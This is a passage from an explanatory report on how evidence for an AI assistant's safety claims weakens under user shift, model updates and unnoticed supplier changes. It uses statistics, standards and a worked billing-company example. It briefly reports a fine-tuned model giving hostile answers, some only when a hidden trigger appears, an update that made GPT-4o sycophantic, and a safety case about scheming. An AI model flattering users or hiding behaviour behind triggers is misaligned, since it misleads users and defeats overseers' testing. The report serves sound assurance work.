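Reweighting also requires knowing how the tests relate to actual use, but designers often choose tests without considering this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 27.0% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed relied on convenience sampling, while 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. Convenience sampling can mislead when, for example, a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so the scores don't predict how a model handles large ones.

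Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, observe that a self-driving car could pass tests covering 100% of the listed scenarios and its remaining risk would still be unknown. A coverage score shows which scenarios the testers tried, but not how often each occurs on the road. The tests can support an estimate of risk only when combined with those frequencies.

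One way to check a test suite is to measure how much its text differs from what users write. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies such measures to two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, and to 9,089 real user queries. The two collections differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries. Passing either one therefore supports a claim about ordinary use only if a further argument connects the test to that use. The comparison doesn't show how close the collections are to real attacks, because no large public record of real attacks is available. The billing company's sub-claim about attackers has the same gap.

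The most direct solution is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the results to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases. Predictions from prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused trouble in the past were correct in 54%, little better than chance.

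To isolate the effect of a change in use, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from when its predecessor was in use and from its own period of use, with the same test set-up. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the largest difference in rate was about 2.5-fold. Larger errors in their forecasts came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live service. In one case, misbehaviour was 21 times as common after release as they had predicted. A company should therefore check that its test set-up gives the assistant the same tools and documents as the live service before blaming a surprising result on its users.

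Even a 2.5-fold difference can decide whether a system stays within its limit. The billing assistant had 3.2 serious failures per 10,000 conversations at release, and multiplying that rate by 2.5 would raise it to 8, just within the limit of 10. If the rate at release had been 5 per 10,000, the same shift would have raised it to 12.5, above the limit.

### Detecting a shift and deciding whether it matters

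The simplest way to detect a shift is to count disputes each week. If the company handles 1,000 conversations a week and 5% are normally disputes, it expects about 50, and chance typically moves that number by about 7. A week with 100 disputes therefore reflects a real change. With only 100 conversations a week, disputes would exceed 10% by chance in about one week in 90, so one such week would be weaker evidence of a shift.

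The count has to cover a recent period. Haensel and colleagues propose a loop for self-driving cars that pools data from the whole fleet, updates the operational profile, recalculates the risk and orders more tests if the risk is too high. Their update adds new counts to all the old ones, so it is slow to detect a sudden change. If the billing company had counted 50,000 conversations with 5% disputes, a week of 1,000 with 25% disputes would raise the running share only to 5.4%. The company's 10% alert would not go off unless the company also checked that week separately.

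Counting also misses a new subject if the sorting software must put every conversation into an existing category. The first solar questions might all end up under "explaining a charge". An "other" category helps if someone regularly reads a sample of it.

General measures of text similarity can detect changes that nobody defined a category for. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied several of these measures to real prompts sent to OpenAI models. One, MAUVE, gives a score near 1 when two collections of text are alike and near 0 when they differ greatly. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different regions scored 0.05.

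Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on prompts from one group or period and tested them on prompts from another. They then compared the answers with those of models trained on prompts from the group or period in the test. The models trained on prompts from a different group or period lost 73% of the comparisons on average, which suggests that training data from the right users is valuable. This figure is not a failure rate, and it doesn't measure how much worse a fixed model gets when its users change.

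How much a shift matters depends on whether the system handles some kinds of demand much worse than others. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which introduces a method called HIP-LLM, varies the assumed mix of the two reading tests mentioned earlier, for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Simple weighted averages show the effect:

| Model | Easier test (BoolQ) | Harder test (RACE-H) | Average with 10% harder questions | Average with 90% harder questions |
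|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 84.6% |

The same change in use lowers GPT-4o's score by 28.5 percentage points and Sonnet 4.5's by less than 5. Monitoring only the questions would raise the same alarm for both models.

A shift can even reduce risk, as when disputes fall back to 5% after customers forget the price rise. A large shift can also leave risk unchanged. If customers started writing short, unpunctuated messages from their phones, a text measure would register a big change, though the assistant might handle those messages just as well. The company can check by grading a few hundred of them. The price rise took the assistant past its limit, but it might barely register on a text measure because customers were already writing about disputes in much the same words.

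## Carrying evidence over to a new model version

Reweighting corrects for a change in customers but not for a change in the assistant, because every old result came from the old model. Suppose the supplier replaces the model with version 2, and the billing company detects the switch through its daily run of 200 fixed questions. The company has 3,000 clean test conversations with version 1 and none with version 2.

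Companies usually either keep all such evidence or discard all of it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). If the billing company keeps all 3,000 conversations, it will claim 0.984 confidence in a model it has never tested. If it discards them, it has to grade another 3,000 to get back to 0.984, and do the same after every update. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes the same problem for self-driving cars, whose software changes often. A few months of new road tests can look tiny next to years of discarded experience.

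### Proven in use

Industrial safety standards have rules for proven-in-use arguments, which rely on a component's past record. *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes a typical case, in which engineers want to use a familiar instrument in a safety system although nobody has assessed it under IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the standard accepts past experience only from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Omron, a maker of automation equipment, cites slightly softer wording, which calls for earlier conditions "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones, with analysis and testing to cover any difference. For existing software, IEC (2016) published requirements for such claims at only the lower two of the standard's four safety levels.

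*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives a statistical reason for this strictness. Each software fault causes a failure only when a particular input arrives. If inputs arrive at random and the faults are rare and independent, the software fails at a constant average rate, which can be estimated from the past record. The rate stays constant only while the software and the mix of inputs stay the same, so a component whose bugs have been fixed usually counts as a different component. The owner must also have recorded every failure and all the time in use.

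Two accidents show what can go wrong. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, where its software had worked. Engineers had left one variable unprotected because they thought its value was physically limited. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, the value went out of range, and both the main and the back-up computer crashed on the first flight in 1996. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its faults had been there from the start but appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to get that fast. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that the machine had run for 50,000 hours without an accident before the first overdose. The lowest level of IEC 61508 would have required 300,000.

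A language model used for customer service would rarely meet these rules, because the supplier changes it and customers who believe wrong advice don't report a failure. Salako and colleagues consider the rules too harsh. They write that small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record should still count, though for somewhat less, and it is difficult to decide how much less.

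### The belief that the new version is no worse

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start from an argument that regulators already accept informally. American rules let a maker of medical devices show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Littlewood and colleagues turn this into a belief with a probability, written here as $\varphi$:

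$$P(p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}}) = \varphi$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the two systems' failure probabilities per demand. They then use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case.

Believing that a new system is no worse than the old one gives little assurance without testing. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system fails every time if that belief is wrong, so its expected failure rate is about 10%. A few successful tests rule out a system that always fails. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and still 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the worst-case expected rate falls to about 5 in 1,000 after 10 demands without failure and 1.04 in 1,000 after 1,000. It never falls below 1 in 1,000, because the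 assessor has given no reason to think that either system is better than that.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using everything known about the old system as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This is too optimistic, even though it assumes no improvement. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 100,000 clean demands is 2.6 in 100,000, but this method gives 0.9 in 100,000. It assumes that if the old system was terrible, the new one is equally terrible, which clean tests soon rule out. But the new system could instead be mediocre, which is still no worse than the old one and much harder to rule out.

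### How much the old tests add

The 2026 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gives an example with numbers close to the billing company's. A self-driving car has operated in a city through autumn and winter, and its owner wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios in spring and summer. For each half of the year, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, which is why $\varphi$ is set at 0.9.

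The paper reports a confidence of 0.844 after 200 clean scenarios in the new season and none from the old. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season raises this to about 0.899. The paper equates those 1,000 old scenarios with about 120 new ones.

The two confidence figures are too high. The starting belief is the same as the billing company's, and by the earlier formula, 200 clean demands raise 0.80 to 0.827. The assignment of probabilities below also satisfies every belief in the example:

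| Probability | Old failure rate | New failure rate | New rate within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same | No |
| 10% | Zero | Just above 1 in 1,000 | No |
| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |

After 1,000 clean old scenarios and 200 clean new ones, this assignment gives confidence of 0.847. The method should report the lowest confidence that any such assignment allows, so the answer can't be 0.899. The formula that Salako and colleagues published in 2021 for these beliefs also gives 0.847. The paper leaves out its proof, so the source of the difference is hard to find. With the lower figure, the old evidence adds two percentage points of confidence instead of five and a half. The number of new scenarios that the old evidence can replace changes less, and is now about 160 for 1,000 old ones.

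In this example the car stays the same and its surroundings change. The paper leaves changes to the system, such as software updates, for future work. Littlewood and colleagues argue that the mathematics is the same in both cases, and their 2020 paper is about replacing the system. The evidence for $\varphi$ differs, however. Weather records can show that summer has fewer difficult scenarios, but a supplier's new model comes with no evidence that is as easy to count.

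### Why more old evidence stops helping

Using the table above, the company can calculate its confidence in version 2 after 200 clean conversations with it, for different amounts of testing of version 1:

| Clean conversations with version 1 | Confidence in version 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.807 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | 0.858 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |

A single clean conversation lowers confidence because it rules out an old version that always fails, the case in which the new version is good. More clean conversations then raise confidence by making it unlikely that the old version broke the limit, which is one of the two cases in which the new version breaks it. After about 2,200 clean conversations, confidence falls again because a long clean record fits an old version that never fails better than one that fails once in 10,000, and the table pairs a perfect old version with a bad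 new one.

The 2026 paper describes the gain as levelling off, but its example stops at 1,000 old scenarios. Salako and colleagues found in 2021 that confidence eventually falls. They expect readers to object to the idea that an excellent old system implies an inadequate new one. But an assessor who is 90% sure that the new system is no worse hasn't said when the other 10% applies, so it could apply when the old system is excellent.

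Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues (2022) solve this with a stronger belief called unconditional improvement. The assessor must be 90% sure that, however good the old system turns out to be, the new one is no worse. Clean results from the old system then always help, but only up to a point. As the old record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence approaches that of a company with no old evidence that began 90% sure of a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. A record of version 1 can therefore at most raise the company's starting confidence from 80% to 90%. Even then, the company would still need 830 clean conversations with version 2 to reach 95% confidence, compared with 1,731 without the old record.

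### What could justify "no worse" for a language model

Salako and colleagues list several grounds for the belief, and a language model meets some of them better than others.

Evidence carries over best when the new version only adds a safety check. If the billing company keeps version 1 and adds a filter that can pass a doubtful answer to staff but can't change it, the new system fails only in conversations where the old one would have failed too. This holds however good version 1 was, so it supports the stronger belief. Some doubt remains, for instance because the extra hand-overs could overwhelm the staff.

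Repairing a fault in an AI model is weaker evidence of safety than repairing one in ordinary software, where programmers can often see which other parts a change affects. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, adjusts numbers that the model uses for every kind of request, so a repair can also change how the model handles unrelated requests. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique that limits in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon.

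The supplier might also argue that version 2 comes from a better development process. But this is evidence about models from the two processes in general, so version 2 could still be an unusually poor product of the better process, or version 1 an unusually good product of the worse one. The argument therefore supports only the weaker belief, under which too much evidence from version 1 eventually counts against version 2.

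The remaining option is the track record of past updates. If the company had compared versions after ten earlier updates and found the new one no worse in nine, ten updates would still be too few to justify setting $\varphi$ at 0.9. With 95% classical confidence, that result would show only that at least 61% of such updates are harmless, and applying it to the next update assumes that update resembles the earlier ones.

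Salako and colleagues show that once $\varphi$ falls below the assessor's confidence that each version meets its target, which is 80% here, the exact value of $\varphi$ no longer affects the result. Under their formula for that case, clean results from the old version never raise the guaranteed confidence in the new one. A company that is 80% sure on other grounds that version 2 meets its target, but only 61% sure that it is no worse than version 1, therefore gains nothing from its old tests by this method.

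### How much behaviour changes between versions

Measurements of real models give little support for a high $\varphi$. The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. GPT-4 also became more cautious, directly answering 5% of a set of sensitive questions instead of 21%, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. When the questions were combined with a well-known trick for getting round refusals, the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 78% to 31%. Whether an assessor saw the GPT-4 update as an improvement or a serious decline would therefore have depended on whether they looked at refusals or arithmetic.

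A small amount of training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In one variant, the bad answers appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, so tests without the trigger would have missed the change. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained on bad examples, and an ordinary update may do far less damage, but its effects may still extend beyond the behavior it was meant to change.

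Ordinary updates can go wrong too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its test results had generally looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery.

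These cases show that a new version can be better in some respects and worse in others, so the company needs a separate $\varphi$ for each sub-claim. For sub-claim 2, the evidence about access rules carries over in full. The cases don't show how often an update makes a model less safe, because researchers and journalists pay most attention to the striking ones. Estimating that would require comparing many consecutive versions on the same safety tests.

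### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

Anthropic has its own conditions for letting a risk assessment cover later models. Appendix 2 of the EU's Code of Practice (full text in the Future of Life Institute copy) has a general test that a company can use to compare one version of a model with a "safe reference model". The comparison is made separately for each kind of large-scale risk, such as help with cyberattacks.

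To serve as a reference, a model must have been through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report at the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The company must know enough about how the model works, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
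- On light-weight tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, it scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. A model that passes is exempt from both the six-monthly updates and evaluation by independent outsiders.

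If each new version only had to be about as safe as the one before, many small declines could add up. The Code limits this danger because a model that skipped part of the full assessment doesn't appear to qualify as a reference, so the company has to keep comparing new versions with one that went through all of it. The exception is a model that was on the market before the Code, which can serve as a reference without having had that assessment.

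A model can also lose its status as a reference, for example if a newly discovered attack shows that its risks were never acceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. That is a long time to rely on a comparison with a model no longer considered safe. The rule on material changes may require an earlier update, but only if the company accepts that the rule applies. In the billing company's list of doubts, the equivalent discovery would reopen every answer based on the old model on the same day.

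### Whether equal scores mean equal safety

The score condition makes sense for some risks. If the reference model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, and the new model is no more capable, the new model is probably too weak as well. This assumes the tests bring out each model's full ability, which lightweight tests may not do.

The scores provide very little evidence about risks that depend on a model's safeguards or on how it tends to behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, point out that a model's tendencies, and with them its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. The Code's third condition covers tendencies and safeguards, but only known differences in them, so a company that hasn't looked for differences can still meet it. The flattering GPT-4o update could have met such a condition on the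 day of its release.

Their study asks when an altered model should count as a new one under the AI Act. They propose measuring how much its behaviour has changed, and compare two ways of doing so. One estimates a model's level in each of several broad abilities and adds up the differences between versions. The other compares the two versions' answers to individual questions, using a measure called CAPA. It takes the observed rate of agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and the rate $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

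$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two versions with identical scores can have very different values of $\kappa$. Suppose each answers 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models with those scores would agree on about 81. If both versions make the same ten mistakes, they agree on all 100 and $\kappa$ is 1. If they make their mistakes on different questions, they agree on only 80 and $\kappa$ is about −0.07.

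Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare broad abilities when deciding whether a model is legally new, because comparing individual answers would require a huge range of tests to represent everything a general-purpose model does. They leave the threshold to policymakers. They also considered simpler measures, such as the amount of computing power or data used in fine-tuning, but found that experiments would first have to link these to changes in behaviour. Betley and colleagues' experiment, which used 6,000 examples, suggests that the amount of data alone would be a poor guide.

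For a safety argument about one narrow service, comparing individual answers seems better. The billing company can give version 2 the customers' questions from its 3,000 test conversations and compare the answers with version 1's. If 2,700 conversations contain the same amounts, the same advice and the same decision about handing over to staff, the old grades still apply to them, and experts need to grade only the other 300. The company should also run version 1 on the same questions again to see how many answers differ by chance. The comparison is limited because a conversation can take a different course once one answer changes, and because the supplier may have trained version 2 on similar questions. But it gives the company direct evidence about version 2, so the company no longer has to guess at $\varphi$ for sub-claim 1.

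## Discounting for time when no change has been seen

Suppose instead that, as far as the billing company can tell, the supplier hasn't changed version 1. Six months after the release tests, the daily run of 200 fixed questions still gives the usual answers, customers ask about the same things, and no alert has gone off. Age alone doesn't make the test results weaker evidence, but the company may have missed a change. It can allow for this by setting an expiry date for the results, by giving them a little less weight each month, or by estimating the chance of an unnoticed change.

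### Expiry dates

Under an expiry date, a test counts in full until a fixed day and then not at all. Confidence in sub-claim 1 would stay at 0.984 until the end of September, then fall on 1 October to 0.80, its level before any testing. This sudden drop is unrealistic, since the assistant may not change at all that night. An expiry date is still useful because anyone can apply it and because someone has to check the assistant when the date arrives.

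British nuclear plants must undergo a safety review every ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B cleared for continued operation*. Guidance from ONR, the nuclear regulator, describes the review as revalidating the safety case until the next review. Ten years may suit a reactor, because its owner controls nearly every modification, but it would be far too long for a model that another firm can replace overnight.

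Proposals for AI usually combine a date with a list of events. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives each piece of evidence a review date, an optional hard expiry and a list of changes that prompt an earlier review. Permission to operate the system also expires, after 90 days for the most serious risks and up to 365 days for the least serious, or sooner if the evidence behind it expires first. Nobody has tested whether these limits are good. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes a similar combination from aviation and adds a named person who must start the revalidation. The EU Code's six-month updates, with their exceptions, follow the same pattern.

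A date also catches the combined effect of many small changes, which a list of events can miss even when the company sees every change. Under Srivastava's default rules, a very small change usually has no effect on the evidence, and Srivastava acknowledges that the rules don't model many such changes adding up. The billing company could approve fifty edits to the assistant's instructions, each harmless on its own, and end up with an assistant to which its test results no longer apply.

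### Fading old results

Medical statisticians have a tool for using old results at less than full weight, called the power prior. They raise the likelihood of the old results to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(p)\;\propto\;L_{\text{new}}(p)\,\times\,L_{\text{old}}(p)^{\alpha}\,\times\,\pi_0(p)$$

Here $p$ is the failure probability, each $L$ is the chance of getting those results if $p$ is the true value, and $\pi_0$ is the belief before any testing. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 counts the old results in full, and setting it to 0 discards them. For counts of successes and failures, this method multiplies the old counts by $\alpha$, so at 0.5 the company's 3,000 clean conversations count as 1,500. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, which compares such methods for clinical trials, notes that the right value can be hard to elicit.

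A forgetting factor applies the same discount again every month. Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues prove in *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (2017) that this is equivalent to using a power prior repeatedly. With a monthly factor of 0.9, the 3,000 conversations count as 1,594 after six months and 847 after a year. The company's confidence falls from 0.984 to 0.944 and then to 0.896.

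Fading also limits how much evidence a company can ever build up. Suppose it grades 1,000 live conversations every month and finds no serious failure. The newest thousand count in full, the previous thousand as 900, the thousand before that as 810, and so on. The total approaches

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1-0.9}=10{,}000$$

After five years, 60,000 clean conversations count as 9,982, and the discounted count can never exceed 10,000. Ten thousand clean conversations support a limit of about 3 in 10,000 with 95% classical confidence, so the company could never support a limit of 1 in 10,000, however long the assistant ran safely. That limit would require a discount factor of about 0.967. The strictest claim the company can make therefore depends on a discount factor that someone chose by hand.

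Fading also reduces the weight of failures. A serious failure in January counts as only 0.28 of a failure the following January, even if nobody has fixed the cause. A company that fades its clean results should keep failures at full weight until it has found and removed their causes.

The ceiling is reasonable if the failure rate drifts over time, because conversations from five years ago are then weak evidence about today's rate. Masegosa and colleagues explain that a constant discount factor suits slow change that is limited in each period. It works poorly when a supplier leaves a model unchanged for eight months and then replaces it. Their method adjusts the factor by comparing each new batch of data with the old, so it can also respond to sudden changes.

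Statisticians originally meant the discount to reflect how much old data differ from new data, not how old they are. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) finds that fully compatible old data should not be discounted. Learning the discount from the data is harder. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds that a common method for this never gives old data full weight, though one would expect it to when large old and new samples agree.

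Rare failures make the comparison even harder. If the assistant's serious failure rate rose from 3.2 to 11 per 10,000, as it did after the price rise, there would be a one-in-three chance of seeing no failure in the next 1,000 conversations. If that happened, the old and new records would both contain no serious failures, and a method that compared them would not discount the old one.

### The chance of an unnoticed change

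The company could instead model the thing it is worried about. Suppose it has 95% confidence in a claim if nothing has changed, and would have 60% if it learned that something had changed but not what. Suppose too that each month brings a 5% chance of a change that nobody notices. Confidence after $t$ months is then

$$C(t)=0.60+(0.95-0.60)\times0.95^{\,t}$$

After six months, the chance that nothing has changed is 0.735 and confidence is about 0.86. After a year, confidence is 0.79, and it keeps falling towards 0.60. It doesn't fall to zero because a changed assistant may still be safe.

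Robots use a similar model, called a persistence filter, to judge whether an object on their map is still where they last saw it. *PreSIST* (2026) explains that an assumption about how long objects stay put determines how quickly belief fades between looks, while a separate model of the robot's detector determines what each look adds. *Perpetua* (2025) lists the filter's weaknesses, two of which also apply to safety tests. Someone has to specify the rate of change in advance, and the filter assumes that anything that has gone will never return. The formula above is therefore too pessimistic if a supplier withdraws a faulty update.

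A change detector slows the decline, because silence from a good one is evidence that nothing has happened. If a detector catches a share $d$ of changes and never gives a false alarm, a month of silence reduces the 5% chance of a change to

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-d)}{1-0.05\,d}$$

| Share of changes caught | Confidence after 6 silent months | Confidence after 12 silent months | Months until confidence falls below 0.90 |
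|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.789 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.873 | 0.813 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.899 | 0.856 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.939 | 0.929 | 29 |

A poor detector barely helps. The last column also gives the company a better way to choose an expiry date. To keep at least 90% confidence, it has to renew its evidence after three months if it has no detector, but can wait more than two years if it has one that catches 90% of changes.

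The company also needs evidence for that 90%. It could make 20 deliberate changes to a copy of the service, such as swapping the model or altering its instructions, and count how many the daily questions reveal. If they reveal 18, the true share of changes they reveal could still be as low as 72%, at 95% classical confidence, and using that figure would shorten the two years to about ten months. Few researchers do anything similar. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews five studies of how deployed models changed and finds that none states how small a change it could have detected.

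Detectors differ greatly in cost and quality. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first piece of its reply. They compared this method with repeating 100 algebra questions and with statistically comparing longer replies. Each method scored how much a model seemed to have changed. The table shows how often an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one, where guessing would give 50%.

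| Method | Altered model scored higher | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities after "x" | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Comparison of longer replies | 67.0% | $146 |

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reveal these probabilities. For the others, they look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two words to begin its answer. Even a tiny change to the model makes it favor one word, so the company can check whether the other stops appearing.

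Neither method shows whether a change matters for safety, and neither would detect a change in customers. A single overall score can also miss a change in the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several components of a model's bias in June and again in August, when the model had the same version name. One component had halved, while a related one had not changed. The company therefore needs a detector for each dependency and a separate estimate of how often each one changes.

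### How often models change without notice

The two papers by Chauvin and colleagues come closest to measuring how often deployed models change. In 2025, they checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers serve models, every hour for a total of 42.8 years across all endpoints. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year for each endpoint, which is about a 7% chance each month. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at one supplier to none at three others. In the 2026 paper, 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days, or roughly 20% a month. The studies covered different endpoints and used different detectors, so the higher rate in the 2026 paper doesn't show that changes are becoming more frequent.

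These rates could be too low or too high. Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold in 2025, so they probably missed small changes, and no supplier confirmed the changes they found. A company would also have known about some of the changes. In 2026, for example, one of the eight changes matched a public notice that a supplier was redirecting requests for one model to another.

More importantly, the rates count changes in a model's output, most of which may be harmless. No published study appears to have measured how often an unnoticed change makes a safety claim about an AI system false, so there is no calibrated figure to put into these formulas. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends basing the time between reviews on a measured rate of decay but doesn't provide one. It describes its own formula, in which confidence falls exponentially, as an illustration.

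### Whether every loss needs a named cause

Some assessors would lower confidence only after a specific event. Each reduction then has a cause that staff can investigate and a remedy they can carry out. If confidence falls only because six months have passed, engineers have nothing to fix. Such a reduction also fits poorly with Assurance 2.0, which addresses specific doubts. Staff may learn to ignore a figure that falls by the same amount every month whatever they do.

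On this view, a time limit still needs a justification. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Google DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below its alert threshold, any model developed before the next regular test would also be below the level of concern. The reviewers objected that the company was working to improve some of the abilities in question. They wanted the safety case to include an explanation of how long it would remain valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

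The case for lowering confidence gradually is that some changes go unseen. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model suppliers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one described in the supplier's safety documents. Suppliers can miss changes too. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

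Months without an observed change do not guarantee that a model will stay the same. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in a dated version of GPT-4o over about six months. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the same version to study how an AI evaluator influences the agents it scores. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. A fault in the experiment could also produce eight exact zeros, although the researchers checked that the procedure and the version name were the same.

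Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish the system from what the company knows about it. When a supplier replaces a model, the system changes suddenly. But if the company doesn't know whether the replacement has happened, its confidence should fall gradually. Srivastava and Sah concede that real decay is often sudden. This is a good objection to using their curve to describe a system, but not to using it to describe an assessor's uncertainty.

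The unnoticed-change model also meets the requirement to name a cause. The company can write "the supplier may have replaced the model, and our daily questions would miss one replacement in ten" in its list of doubts, and then act on it. If it later gets proof that the model never changed, this doubt disappears and confidence returns to 0.95. Under a forgetting factor, the old tests would stay discounted even after such proof.

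Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. When evidence goes stale, they suggest raising the uncertainty about a claim without increasing the belief that it is false. They also suggest using a drift monitor to prompt a reassessment. They leave the discounting rule to future work.

### Choosing a rule for each claim

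The billing company can match the rule to what it can observe. Sub-claim 2, on access rules, should lose support only after an event, because the company controls the database and can compare its permissions with the approved list every day. For the supplier's model, the company should use the unnoticed-change model, because replacements are sudden and it can measure how well it detects them. A forgetting factor suits the monthly stream of graded conversations if customers' habits shift slowly. For sub-claim 3, on attackers, a short expiry date is best, because new techniques appear where the company can't see them and it can't estimate how often they appear.

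The company can use its own history to estimate how often the supplier makes unnoticed changes. Suppose careful audits of the past 24 months find one change that everybody had missed. That is about 4% a month, but a single event is too little evidence to rely on. The company could count the 2025 average of 7% as one change in 14 months and add its own record, which makes two changes in 38 months, or 5.3% a month. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. With the earlier figures of 0.95 and 0.60, confidence after six months would be 0.85 at a rate of 5.3% and 0.76 at 12%.

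*Which Objects Stay?* (2026) uses this kind of updating to learn how often each object on a robot's map moves. When an object moves, the robot resets its belief about the object's location but keeps the object's history. Similarly, after a supplier replaces a model, the company should run new tests but keep using its record of the supplier's past changes.

Sub-claim 4 depends on graders, whose standards may slip without any single event causing it. Laboratory measuring instruments can drift in the same way. *Reliability analysis methods for calibration intervals* describes checking groups of instruments at different times after their last calibration and recording how many are out of tolerance. The laboratory then chooses an interval that keeps a target share of them within tolerance. *GMP 11* (2019), from the American standards institute NIST, sets that target at 95% for secondary sources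 of measurement error and 99% for more important ones.

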